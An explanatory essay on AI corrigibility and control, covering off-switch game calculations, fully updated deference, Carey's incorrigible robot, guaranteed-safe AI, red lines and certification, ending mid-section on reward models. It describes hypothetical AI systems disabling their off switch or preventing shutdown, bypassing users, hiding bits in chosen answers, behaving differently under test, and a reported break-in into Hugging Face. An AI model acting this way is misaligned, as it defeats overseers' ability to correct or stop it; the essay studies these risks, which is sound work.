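In the earlier off-switch example, the action was worth +10 or −10 and the robot was 60 per cent sure it was good. Waiting was better than acting at once if the human's probability $e$ of making the wrong call was below 0.4. Now suppose the robot studies the human until it is 95 per cent sure the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 0.05.

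In general, if the robot believes the action is good with probability $p$, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$. Deferring is better when $e < 1 - p$, that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
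|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

If the robot's probabilities are accurate, people gain when it becomes confident enough to stop deferring, because it then makes fewer mistakes than they do. But suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure of actions that are good only 60 per cent of the time. Acting alone is then actually worth 2, while waiting for the human in the table would have been worth 5. People most need a veto when the robot is overconfident, which is also when it is least likely to defer to them.

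Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can about people's preferences has no further reason to defer to them. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published a short exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky.

In Alexander's example, an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI drops the first theory. If making only the right product scores 100 and making only a wrong one scores 0, choosing either of the two remaining products is worth 50 on average, and so is making half of each. If people would achieve 60 without the AI, it should let the programmer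 switch it off.

MIRI points out that the AI could instead prevent the shutdown, find out which product people want, and then make it, which is worth nearly 100. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that a robot with other sources of the same information might prefer to disable its off switch and learn before deciding.

This would do no harm if people wanted either paperclips or staples. If they want neither, the AI will still settle on one, and nothing they do afterwards will change that. Even if the programmer tries to switch it off, the AI can't infer that both options are wrong, because its hypotheses don't include that possibility.

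### Russell's reply

Russell answered that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. An AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given zero probability to every future without paperclips or staples. He would start the AI with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and let it converge gradually while it acts cautiously and asks permission. He also denied that the AI could simply choose to keep observing. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, it is an action like any other, and the AI should let people veto it. For example, an AI that blocks train tracks while observing cannot be sure that people will let it stay.

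Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring before it is certain, as soon as further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting it. He added that the AI can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule that people can now state to end up far from true human values. Even with a perfect rule, he said, people still could not stop the AI, although they would not need to.

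Alexander thought they disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Russell's point about harmless observation also depends on whether that can happen. If the AI takes a veto as evidence that it should stop, it will stop, but if its model leads it to interpret the veto as a human error, it has no reason to.

Russell expects machines always to remain uncertain about large areas of human preference, so he could reply that they never become fully updated. Even slight uncertainty can be enough to make a robot wait when mistakes are very harmful. Suppose a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10, and the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 8.99 and waiting is worth $9.99 - 10.99e$, so the robot still waits for a person whose error rate $e$ is below about 9 per cent.

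Uncertainty makes a robot defer to people only if they can resolve it. In the situations Russell has in mind, nobody has ever had to choose, so people may not know what they want either. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, a robot that is 60 per cent sure an action is good can expect 2 from acting. If the human is wrong 45 per cent of the time, it can expect only 1.5 from waiting for the human to decide.

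Uncertainty can also remain because people's behaviour is ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a robot can stay uncertain about a person's goal even if the person never errs, because the same action can be best for two different goals. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want a pie or biscuits. Sifting flour is the only good first step for the pie, but for biscuits, sifting flour and melting butter are equally good. A robot that sees her sift flour should give the pie a probability of two thirds. The paper treats this limit on what the robot can learn as a source of incorrigibility, whereas Russell's argument needs lasting uncertainty to be a safeguard.

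Russell also told Alexander that small errors would not matter much, because if the prior excludes people's true preferences but includes others that are 0.1 per cent different, people would still get 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He measures the error by how much benefit is lost, but the dispute is over whether a small mistake about preferences can cause a large loss. Suppose that the value of a future is the product of ten things people need, each scored from 0 to 1, and the machine's version leaves out one of them. The machine has the other nine right, but if it drives the missing one to zero, people get nothing.

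### When the machine starts from a wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, showed how a single programming error can remove a robot's deference from the start. In Carey's game, a person's preference $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so it believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

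The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both values are greater than 1. It is uncertain about $\theta$, as Russell wants, but certain of the formula that turns $\theta$ into a reward. That formula implies that a person with either preference should recommend the risky action, so the robot cannot learn from the person's instructions which value of $\theta$ is right. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, people lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

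Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Carey then considered a robot with hard-coded obedience to shutdown orders. The person can tell this robot to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

Even hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, and Carey's attempts to fix this also had faults. If designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If they give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but not when it can gain a little by using the switch's parts for something else.

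The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not cover these cases because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. People want an off switch in case the designers made a mistake, so a guarantee that requires flawless design is of limited use. Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about the formula too would not solve the problem, because it would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to calculate. Designers would have to use approximations, and any of these could introduce new mistakes. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small piece of code that people can check thoroughly.

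### When the machine knows things that people do not

Deference can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. The original off-switch game assumes the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

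| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average across both versions is then 1. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. A user with version 1.0 would have blocked the legacy code, so she benefits when the assistant runs it without asking.

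Under this plan, the user can also infer from the assistant's waiting that it has modern code. As a result, some obvious remedies, such as giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer less. In a version with three operating systems, the assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. But if she knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant act alone on one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the assistant less information, or letting it send more messages, has the same effect.

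Full communication solves the problem in principle. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, it can always wait, and the average rises to 2. But a capable AI might know far more than it could explain.

The assistant bypasses the user only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff function may not capture everything people care about, and the plan with the highest expected payoff may then be bad in practice. Their games last one round and include no penalty for asking the user, and they leave open how often such cases occur outside their examples.

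### Ranking deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent gets five separate rewards, in descending order of importance, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. It maximises a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference.

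Suppose the task is worth between −10 and +10 and has a weight of 1. In the simplest case, weights of 43, 30, 22 and 21 for the other four meet Nayebi's conditions. The agent scores +1 on deference for waiting and −1 for acting alone, so with a weight of 43, waiting gains it 86 points. Lying changes the total by at most 44 points, side effects by at most 21 and the task by at most 20. These add up to 85, so the agent always waits.

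Because this calculation does not use the agent's beliefs about people, the agent still waits when the human makes mistakes or when either side has private information. The sign error Carey describes would not stop it from waiting if the error were in the task reward, but would if it were in the deference reward. Designers therefore have less to get right, which is close to what Carey wanted.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can wait for permission every time and still do harm on average, if people approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that people switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Unlike Russell's machine, which defers only if people judge well, Nayebi's defers regardless, and people's good judgement makes deferring worthwhile.

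The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Nayebi's theorem for long tasks requires certain safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible sum of the five rewards in one step. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The agent must then value a reward one step later at less than a ninth of an immediate one. An agent that planned a week's work would have to give later rewards much more weight than that.

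Nayebi also acknowledges that engineers would have to train accurate measures of honesty and side effects for agents that work for hours with many tools, and that existing measures suit short conversations. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that attackers have modified will ever misbehave, though people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Whether preferences are the right target

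In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues challenge the assumption, shared by assistance games and RLHF, that a reward function can represent what a person wants. They argue that people build their preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, and that some of these values cannot be measured on a common scale.

Suppose Alice cannot decide between becoming a teacher and a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal in value to her, an extra £500 a year for either one would make her choose it, but it doesn't. No reward function describes her, because every reward function makes one career better or the two exactly equal. A robot in an assistance game would assume that she has a ranking it has not yet discovered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a robot would steer people who had not yet formed a preference towards the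 option it had calculated to be best.

This strengthens MIRI's argument. Yudkowsky fears a machine whose theories are all false, and Russell replies that a weak prior would prevent this. But if Alice's preferences are incomplete, even a prior that covers every possible reward function leaves out her true preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines follow standards suited to their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, so the proposal keeps this part of Russell's. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide and stays neutral about the answer. It gives people's deeper values priority over their immediate requests, and it may refuse to help harm others. The people affected by a system would negotiate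 its standards, rather than have it maximise the sum of everyone's preferences. On this account, RLHF already teaches standards more than preferences, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a route to control that does not depend on uncertainty. Suppose an assistant scores 9 points on average for easy questions and 3 for hard ones. If it maximises its total over time, it gains by persuading the user to ask easy questions. It has even more reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then score nothing. Drawing on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they propose a machine that ranks outcomes only within a given schedule of tasks and has no preference between schedules. It would try to do each task well but would have no reason to influence which task came next or when someone switched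 it off. They say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale, and they accept that uncertainty about the objective might also remove the incentive to interfere.

Russell's broad definition of preferences answers part of the criticism. He defines them as rankings of whole futures, so someone who values fairness, or who wants to make her own career decisions, ranks futures with those features higher. A robot that understood that Alice wanted to make her own career decisions would leave them to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that reward functions work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They regard serving the preferences people would have if they knew more as a partial solution when better information would change people's minds. This does not cover changes that have nothing to do with better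 information, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some preferences through their dealings with the machine.

Role-based standards also depend on people's preferences. A good assistant still has to find out which pie filling Alice wants, and people negotiating a standard will argue for the one they prefer. But a standard can require the assistant to leave career decisions to Alice even when it is confident about what she would choose. A robot in an assistance game would leave them to her only if it had correctly learned how much she wanted to decide for herself.

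## The case for proofs and red lines

By 2024 Russell wanted more than machines that are uncertain about people's preferences. He also wanted governments to block the release of AI systems until developers had proved that the systems would never do certain dangerous things. He wanted this because an assistance game describes a machine that someone could build, but does not stop a company from building something else. Companies were building language models, which he thinks absorb human goals, and assistance games were not ready to compete with them. A rule about what developers may release applies to every system, however they built it.

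### Why Russell asks for red lines

In his July 2024 talk, Russell rejected the demand that developers prove their systems safe. He said "safe" was too general to define because it depends on context and culture. Advice on fasting, for example, may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

Some acts, however, are plainly unacceptable, and people can define them without deciding exactly where safety ends. Russell's examples are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. He calls these red lines, meaning clearly defined behaviours that an AI system must never show, whatever the benefits. Ideally, the definitions would be clear enough for a program to detect violations. Developers would have to show before release that their systems would not cross the lines. As a backup, he suggests a detector that nobody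 can remove and an off switch that activates when the detector finds a violation.

This off switch does not depend on what the machine believes. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it should copy itself would still break Russell's rule if it did so without permission. Red lines therefore avoid the problem of fully updated deference, if the detector and the switch work.

A red line against self-copying is clearer than one against advising terrorists, because self-copying depends on where a system's files are. Advising a terrorist is harder to define because it depends on who is asking and how much the answer helps. An explanation of how viruses enter cells, for example, could be useful to a student or an attacker.

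Russell wants proof because ordinary testing cannot rule out very small risks. In his February 2026 interview with Sinha, he asked what chance of failure people would tolerate if failure meant human extinction, and suggested one in a million or one in a trillion. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Testers would need about 3 million uses without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below one in a million, and about 3 trillion to be as confident that it is below one in a trillion. The result would also hold only if the conditions of use matched those of the tests, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently in it.

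### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design for obtaining such guarantees. Its co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They and two other co-authors had discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023 how similar their plans were.

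Guaranteed-safe AI is AI deployed with a checkable proof or bound that it meets a stated safety specification. The design has three components besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the AI or its outputs against the specification, using the world model to predict what would happen.

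The world model can include several accounts of how the world works. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of accounts that remain plausible, and $\pi$ the AI's policy. In a simple case, the verifier has to show that

$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{violation} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation.

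One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. For each sequence, the AI must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

Suppose the limit is one in a million, and biologists have three plausible accounts of what a sequence would do, with risks of 1 in 10 million, 1 in 2 million and 1 in 50,000. If the biologists gave these accounts probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, the average risk would be about 1 in 6 million, and the sequence would pass. But if they had no sound basis for those probabilities, a cautious verifier would use the highest of the three risks and reject the sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle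 both situations, which they call Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty respectively.

The screening system is uncertain about biology but doesn't need to be uncertain about its own objective. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a particular method for building the AI whose outputs the verifier checks. That AI could pursue a fixed objective, or even goals absorbed from human text, as long as its outputs reach the world only through the verifier. For a task with a good specification, guaranteed-safe AI could therefore replace Russell's earlier proposal.

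Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely. Once the risk is below the limit, the AI gains nothing by reducing it further, whereas the dirt-collecting robot can always earn more reward by collecting more dirt. This requirement limits the pressure to exploit mistakes in the specification but does not remove it. An AI searching for profitable DNA sequences could still find ones that the world model wrongly classifies as harmless.

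### Whether anyone can specify the world and harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing, or even whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On that estimate, perfect software would reduce a 50 per cent chance of failure only to 40 per cent.

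Dickson is equally sceptical about DNA screening. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader commented that he was attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

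Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that the guarantees concern a model of the world, but argued that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. To test whether a virus could infect people, she proposed checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepted for the sake of caution.

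Ammann's method needs far less computation than simulating a body, but it still relies on biologists knowing every way into the cell. It also covers only infection. A proof that no virus can enter a cell would not rule out harm from toxic chemicals, which the specification in the 2024 paper includes, or from a sequence inserted directly into a person's DNA, a risk Dickson had pointed out.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, a plan the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Ammann suggests checking only a few steps at a time and keeping a simpler backup system that can take over. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup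 could still recover. Somebody must still justify the value of $\delta$ with evidence about the world, which mathematics cannot supply.

Harm is also difficult to specify. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a patient's health is scored from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.8. If a robot pharmacist gives her the wrong medicine and she ends up at 0.3, when the right one would have brought her to 0.9, that counts as harm. But if she was already close to death and the default was 0.2, the same mistake would not count, because 0.3 is above the default. The scores and the default depend on judgements about what matters to people, so the definition requires some of the information about preferences that Russell thinks nobody can write down in full.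 Dalrymple and colleagues call it only a starting point.

People's behaviour is a further difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier could require safety in every case. This may work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can move only so far in a second. It would not work for a chatbot, because someone might do something terrible after reading almost any sentence, and the verifier would have to reject them all. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

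But Ammann also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a cautious but reliable model of human psychology, and how much valuable work would be left if developers restricted such systems to verifiable tasks.

Other critics object to the claims made for formal verification more than to the method. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes the method and wants it in a varied research effort, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, and reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves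 every case efficiently. That result concerns the hardest cases, so engineers could still design systems that are easy to check, though today's large language models are not designed that way.

### Formal oracles and proof-carrying code

One way to avoid Dickson's objection is to restrict the AI to mathematics. Russell proposed formal oracles, systems that only choose the next valid step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. A separate program can check each step, so the oracle can state only true consequences of the information it receives. He thought such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and could still be extremely valuable. He said formal oracles might be a third option if people had to choose between shutting AI down and losing control of it.

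An oracle cannot state a falsehood as a theorem, but it might still convey hidden information through its choice among correct solutions. If a problem has 1,024 of them, that choice could carry ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The oracle could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. People would also have to translate real problems into mathematics, and a solution could be proved correct even if they translated the problem wrongly.

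Russell also wants to stop people who have no interest in following the law from running unsafe software. He proposes using proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a programmer supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. The computer checks the proof first and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking it is quick and does not require trust in the programmer. Russell would have computer chips do this checking, and would design approved software not to run on chips that don't. People who wanted approved software would then have to buy the new chips, which would speed up their adoption.

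Proof-carrying code suits rules about programs, such as a ban on reading another program's memory. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the program that runs the model mostly multiplies numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters. A proof that the program multiplies correctly would not show that the model will never explain how to make a weapon. Russell told Sinha that people could at most prove current systems unsafe, because nobody understands how they work.

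Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of her or a different one with hidden faults. Ammann would address this by combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees to cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

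### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal keeps the uncertainty in Russell's design but removes the pursuit of an objective. In 2025 he and his colleagues described Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events without trying to cause them. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts estimate the uncertainty of their outputs.

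Dalrymple and colleagues had described the statistical method a year earlier. From data $D$, the system infers a probability $P(T \mid D)$ for each theory $T$. It can then estimate the chance that an action $a$ will cause harm by averaging over the theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T).$$

Suppose one theory has a probability of 70 per cent and implies that an action is harmless. A second has 25 per cent and implies a 1 per cent chance of harm, and a third has 5 per cent and implies a 40 per cent chance. The average chance of harm, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.25 per cent, so a rule blocking any action with more than a 1 per cent chance would block this one. A system that kept only its most probable theory would put the risk at zero, just as training a single reward model discards the other reward functions that fit the data. Exact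 calculation is usually impossible when there are many theories, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the average, and expect the approximation to improve with more computation.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems plan to do. Scientist AI needs no reason to accept being switched off, because it has no goal that a shutdown would block. A robot in an assistance game, by contrast, has a goal, and allows a shutdown only when it believes this is the best way to serve people.

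A system without goals helps people less directly. It can estimate how likely Alice is to want a cherry pie, but it will not bake one. Somebody has to decide what to do with its answers. A developer could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio's design therefore still needs rules about how people use it.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

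The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple began in 2024 to try to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

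The programme changed course because AI advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think the competition would probably end without a winner, since ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

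In May 2026 Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple has described one idea, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An earlier US military research programme gave grounds for optimism when its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying software this way used to require a great deal of expert labour, which Ammann expects AI to reduce.

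According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser and Ammann has taken over. The programme will end in late 2027. ARIA still reviews proposals for a few more projects in quarterly rounds, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026.

The new focus fits Dickson's view of what formal methods do well, since software is already a system of symbols, but it does less to constrain the most powerful AI. A verified firewall can keep an AI system out of a power station whatever its objective, but it doesn't affect how the system behaves elsewhere. The programme also still depends partly on the AI that writes the proofs, and one of Ammann's open questions is whether the best models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

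One strand of the programme still deals with people's preferences. It studies how the groups affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks when nobody knows those preferences completely. Proofs show whether a system meets a specification, but people still have to work out what the specification should require.

### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

Scientists began to agree on specific red lines before anyone knew how to prove that a system would respect them. In March 2024 Russell, Bengio and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and issued a joint statement listing five. It said that no AI system should:

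- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or tendency to do any of these things.

Some of these rules are closer than others to the clear definitions Russell wants. A detector could look for unauthorised copies, but someone has to judge when a gain in power is "undue". A regulator who uses tests to check the other rules also needs the last one, because the results are unreliable if systems hide what they can do.

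Fast Company's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025) reports that former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers then launched a political campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations in September 2025. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence led it with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. According to *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, the French centre's executive director argued that countries should settle on prohibitions even if they could not yet agree on how to use AI.

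The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with rules already in operation and strong means of enforcing them. More than 300 prominent figures later supported it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, according to its website. The campaign left governments to decide which behaviours to prohibit.

The campaign helped bring red lines into international discussions. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists them among the priorities for the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, but that is still far from enforceable rules. In September 2026, about three months before the deadline, Russell was still saying that the United States, China and other countries needed to agree on minimum standards.

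By then, AI systems had already crossed one of the red lines Russell had proposed. In 2024 he had named break-ins as an example of plainly unacceptable behaviour, and he later told NDTV that OpenAI had lost control of systems that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole information. OpenAI could recognise the problem without a better definition, but no rule had required it to show beforehand that its systems would not do this.

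### Certification instead of a slower pace

Russell gave that interview shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development. Russell compared merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted governments to set conditions that a system must meet before release, and described these conditions as a barrier across the track. Aircraft makers and drug companies already have to meet such conditions.

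Reports differ on how far Russell disagreed with Amodei. InternetUA reported in October 2026 that Russell criticised Anthropic's proposal and called for mandatory state certification of AI models before they reach the market. But in the NDTV interview, he said that Amodei's essay recognised the need for a barrier and that this was the right thing to ask for. He seems to have objected to treating speed as the main issue, since a slower company could still release a dangerous system.

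Under a certification rule, the length of any delay would depend on the evidence. Russell told Sinha that a moratorium could be very short, and that if someone developed safe artificial general intelligence the next day, they should go ahead. But he said companies probably could not provide convincing evidence that their current systems would stay within even a few red lines. Applied strictly, his rule would keep those systems off the market until developers found a different way to build them.

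According to Russell, companies argue that the public has no right to impose requirements they cannot work out how to meet. He blames the companies' choice of technology for this difficulty. In the 2024 talk, he imagined an aviation industry that tried to carry passengers on giant birds. The breeders could not give regulators the evidence of safety they asked for, because the birds kept eating passengers or dropping them in the sea. The regulators would have been right to refuse approval, even though no breeder could meet their standard.

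Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, similarly says in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative limits on its risk should be illegal, as selling drugs without such limits already is. But the comparison with drugs and aircraft suggests a standard weaker than proof, since regulators approve drugs after trials on samples of patients and certify aircraft partly through testing. A certificate based on similar evidence would be easier for AI companies to obtain, but it would have the weaknesses of testing that made Russell ask for proofs.

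A national rule would not bind developers elsewhere. Russell compares the problem to that of ozone-damaging refrigerator chemicals, which countries agreed to ban because the damage threatened everyone. AI may be harder to police, because countries would have to check what their rivals' computers were doing. Ammann argues that independently checkable proofs could help, since rivals could confirm that a system met an agreed rule without learning everything about it.

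### How much each approach has to specify

Designers have to specify less for a red line than for an assistance game. If a person's preferences depended on 20 independent yes-or-no questions, the starting distribution in an assistance game would have to cover more than a million combinations of answers. To set a red line on one of those questions, designers would need to define only that question.

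| | Assistance game | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | A distribution over everything people might want | A definition of each forbidden act |
| What happens if they leave something out | The machine may never learn that people want it | The machine may do it |
| What happens as the machine grows more confident | It has less reason to defer | The rule stays the same |
| What the machine learns about being useful | What this particular person wants | Nothing |

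The smaller specification gives less protection. A system forbidden to copy itself might persuade an employee to make the copy, which would obey the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. A machine in an assistance game would consider whether people wanted another copy to exist, however it was made. Designers could extend the rule to cover persuasion, but each extension would require them to define more human behaviour, and the definition would become harder to check.

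The two approaches can also work together. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an assistance game to write a safety specification, and then proving that an AI playing the game benefits the human. Such a proof would need assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, so it would face the difficulties that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A separate red line against self-copying would not need those assumptions, so it would still apply if they were wrong.

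Russell presents formal methods as complementary to assistance games. In the February 2026 interview, after describing acts AI must never commit, he said the first question for developers was still what the system's objective should be, and answered that it should be to further human interests and nothing else. Red lines do not specify how a machine could do that. But if governments adopt them before dangerous systems are in use, they could keep those systems off the market while researchers try to build a system that pursues this objective.

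## Do trained assistants stay uncertain about what people want?

If RLHF carried out Russell's proposal, the assistants it produces should be uncertain about what people want and act on that uncertainty. Uncertainty could exist in the reward model that scores answers during training, in the assistant's guess about a user's goal, or in its decision to ask a question or wait, but its presence in one of these does not guarantee its presence in another.

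### Ensembles of reward models

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. This causes a problem called over-optimisation when a language model is trained to get high scores. Its answers improve at first, but training then favours answers that score higher than they should, and quality falls while the scores keep rising.

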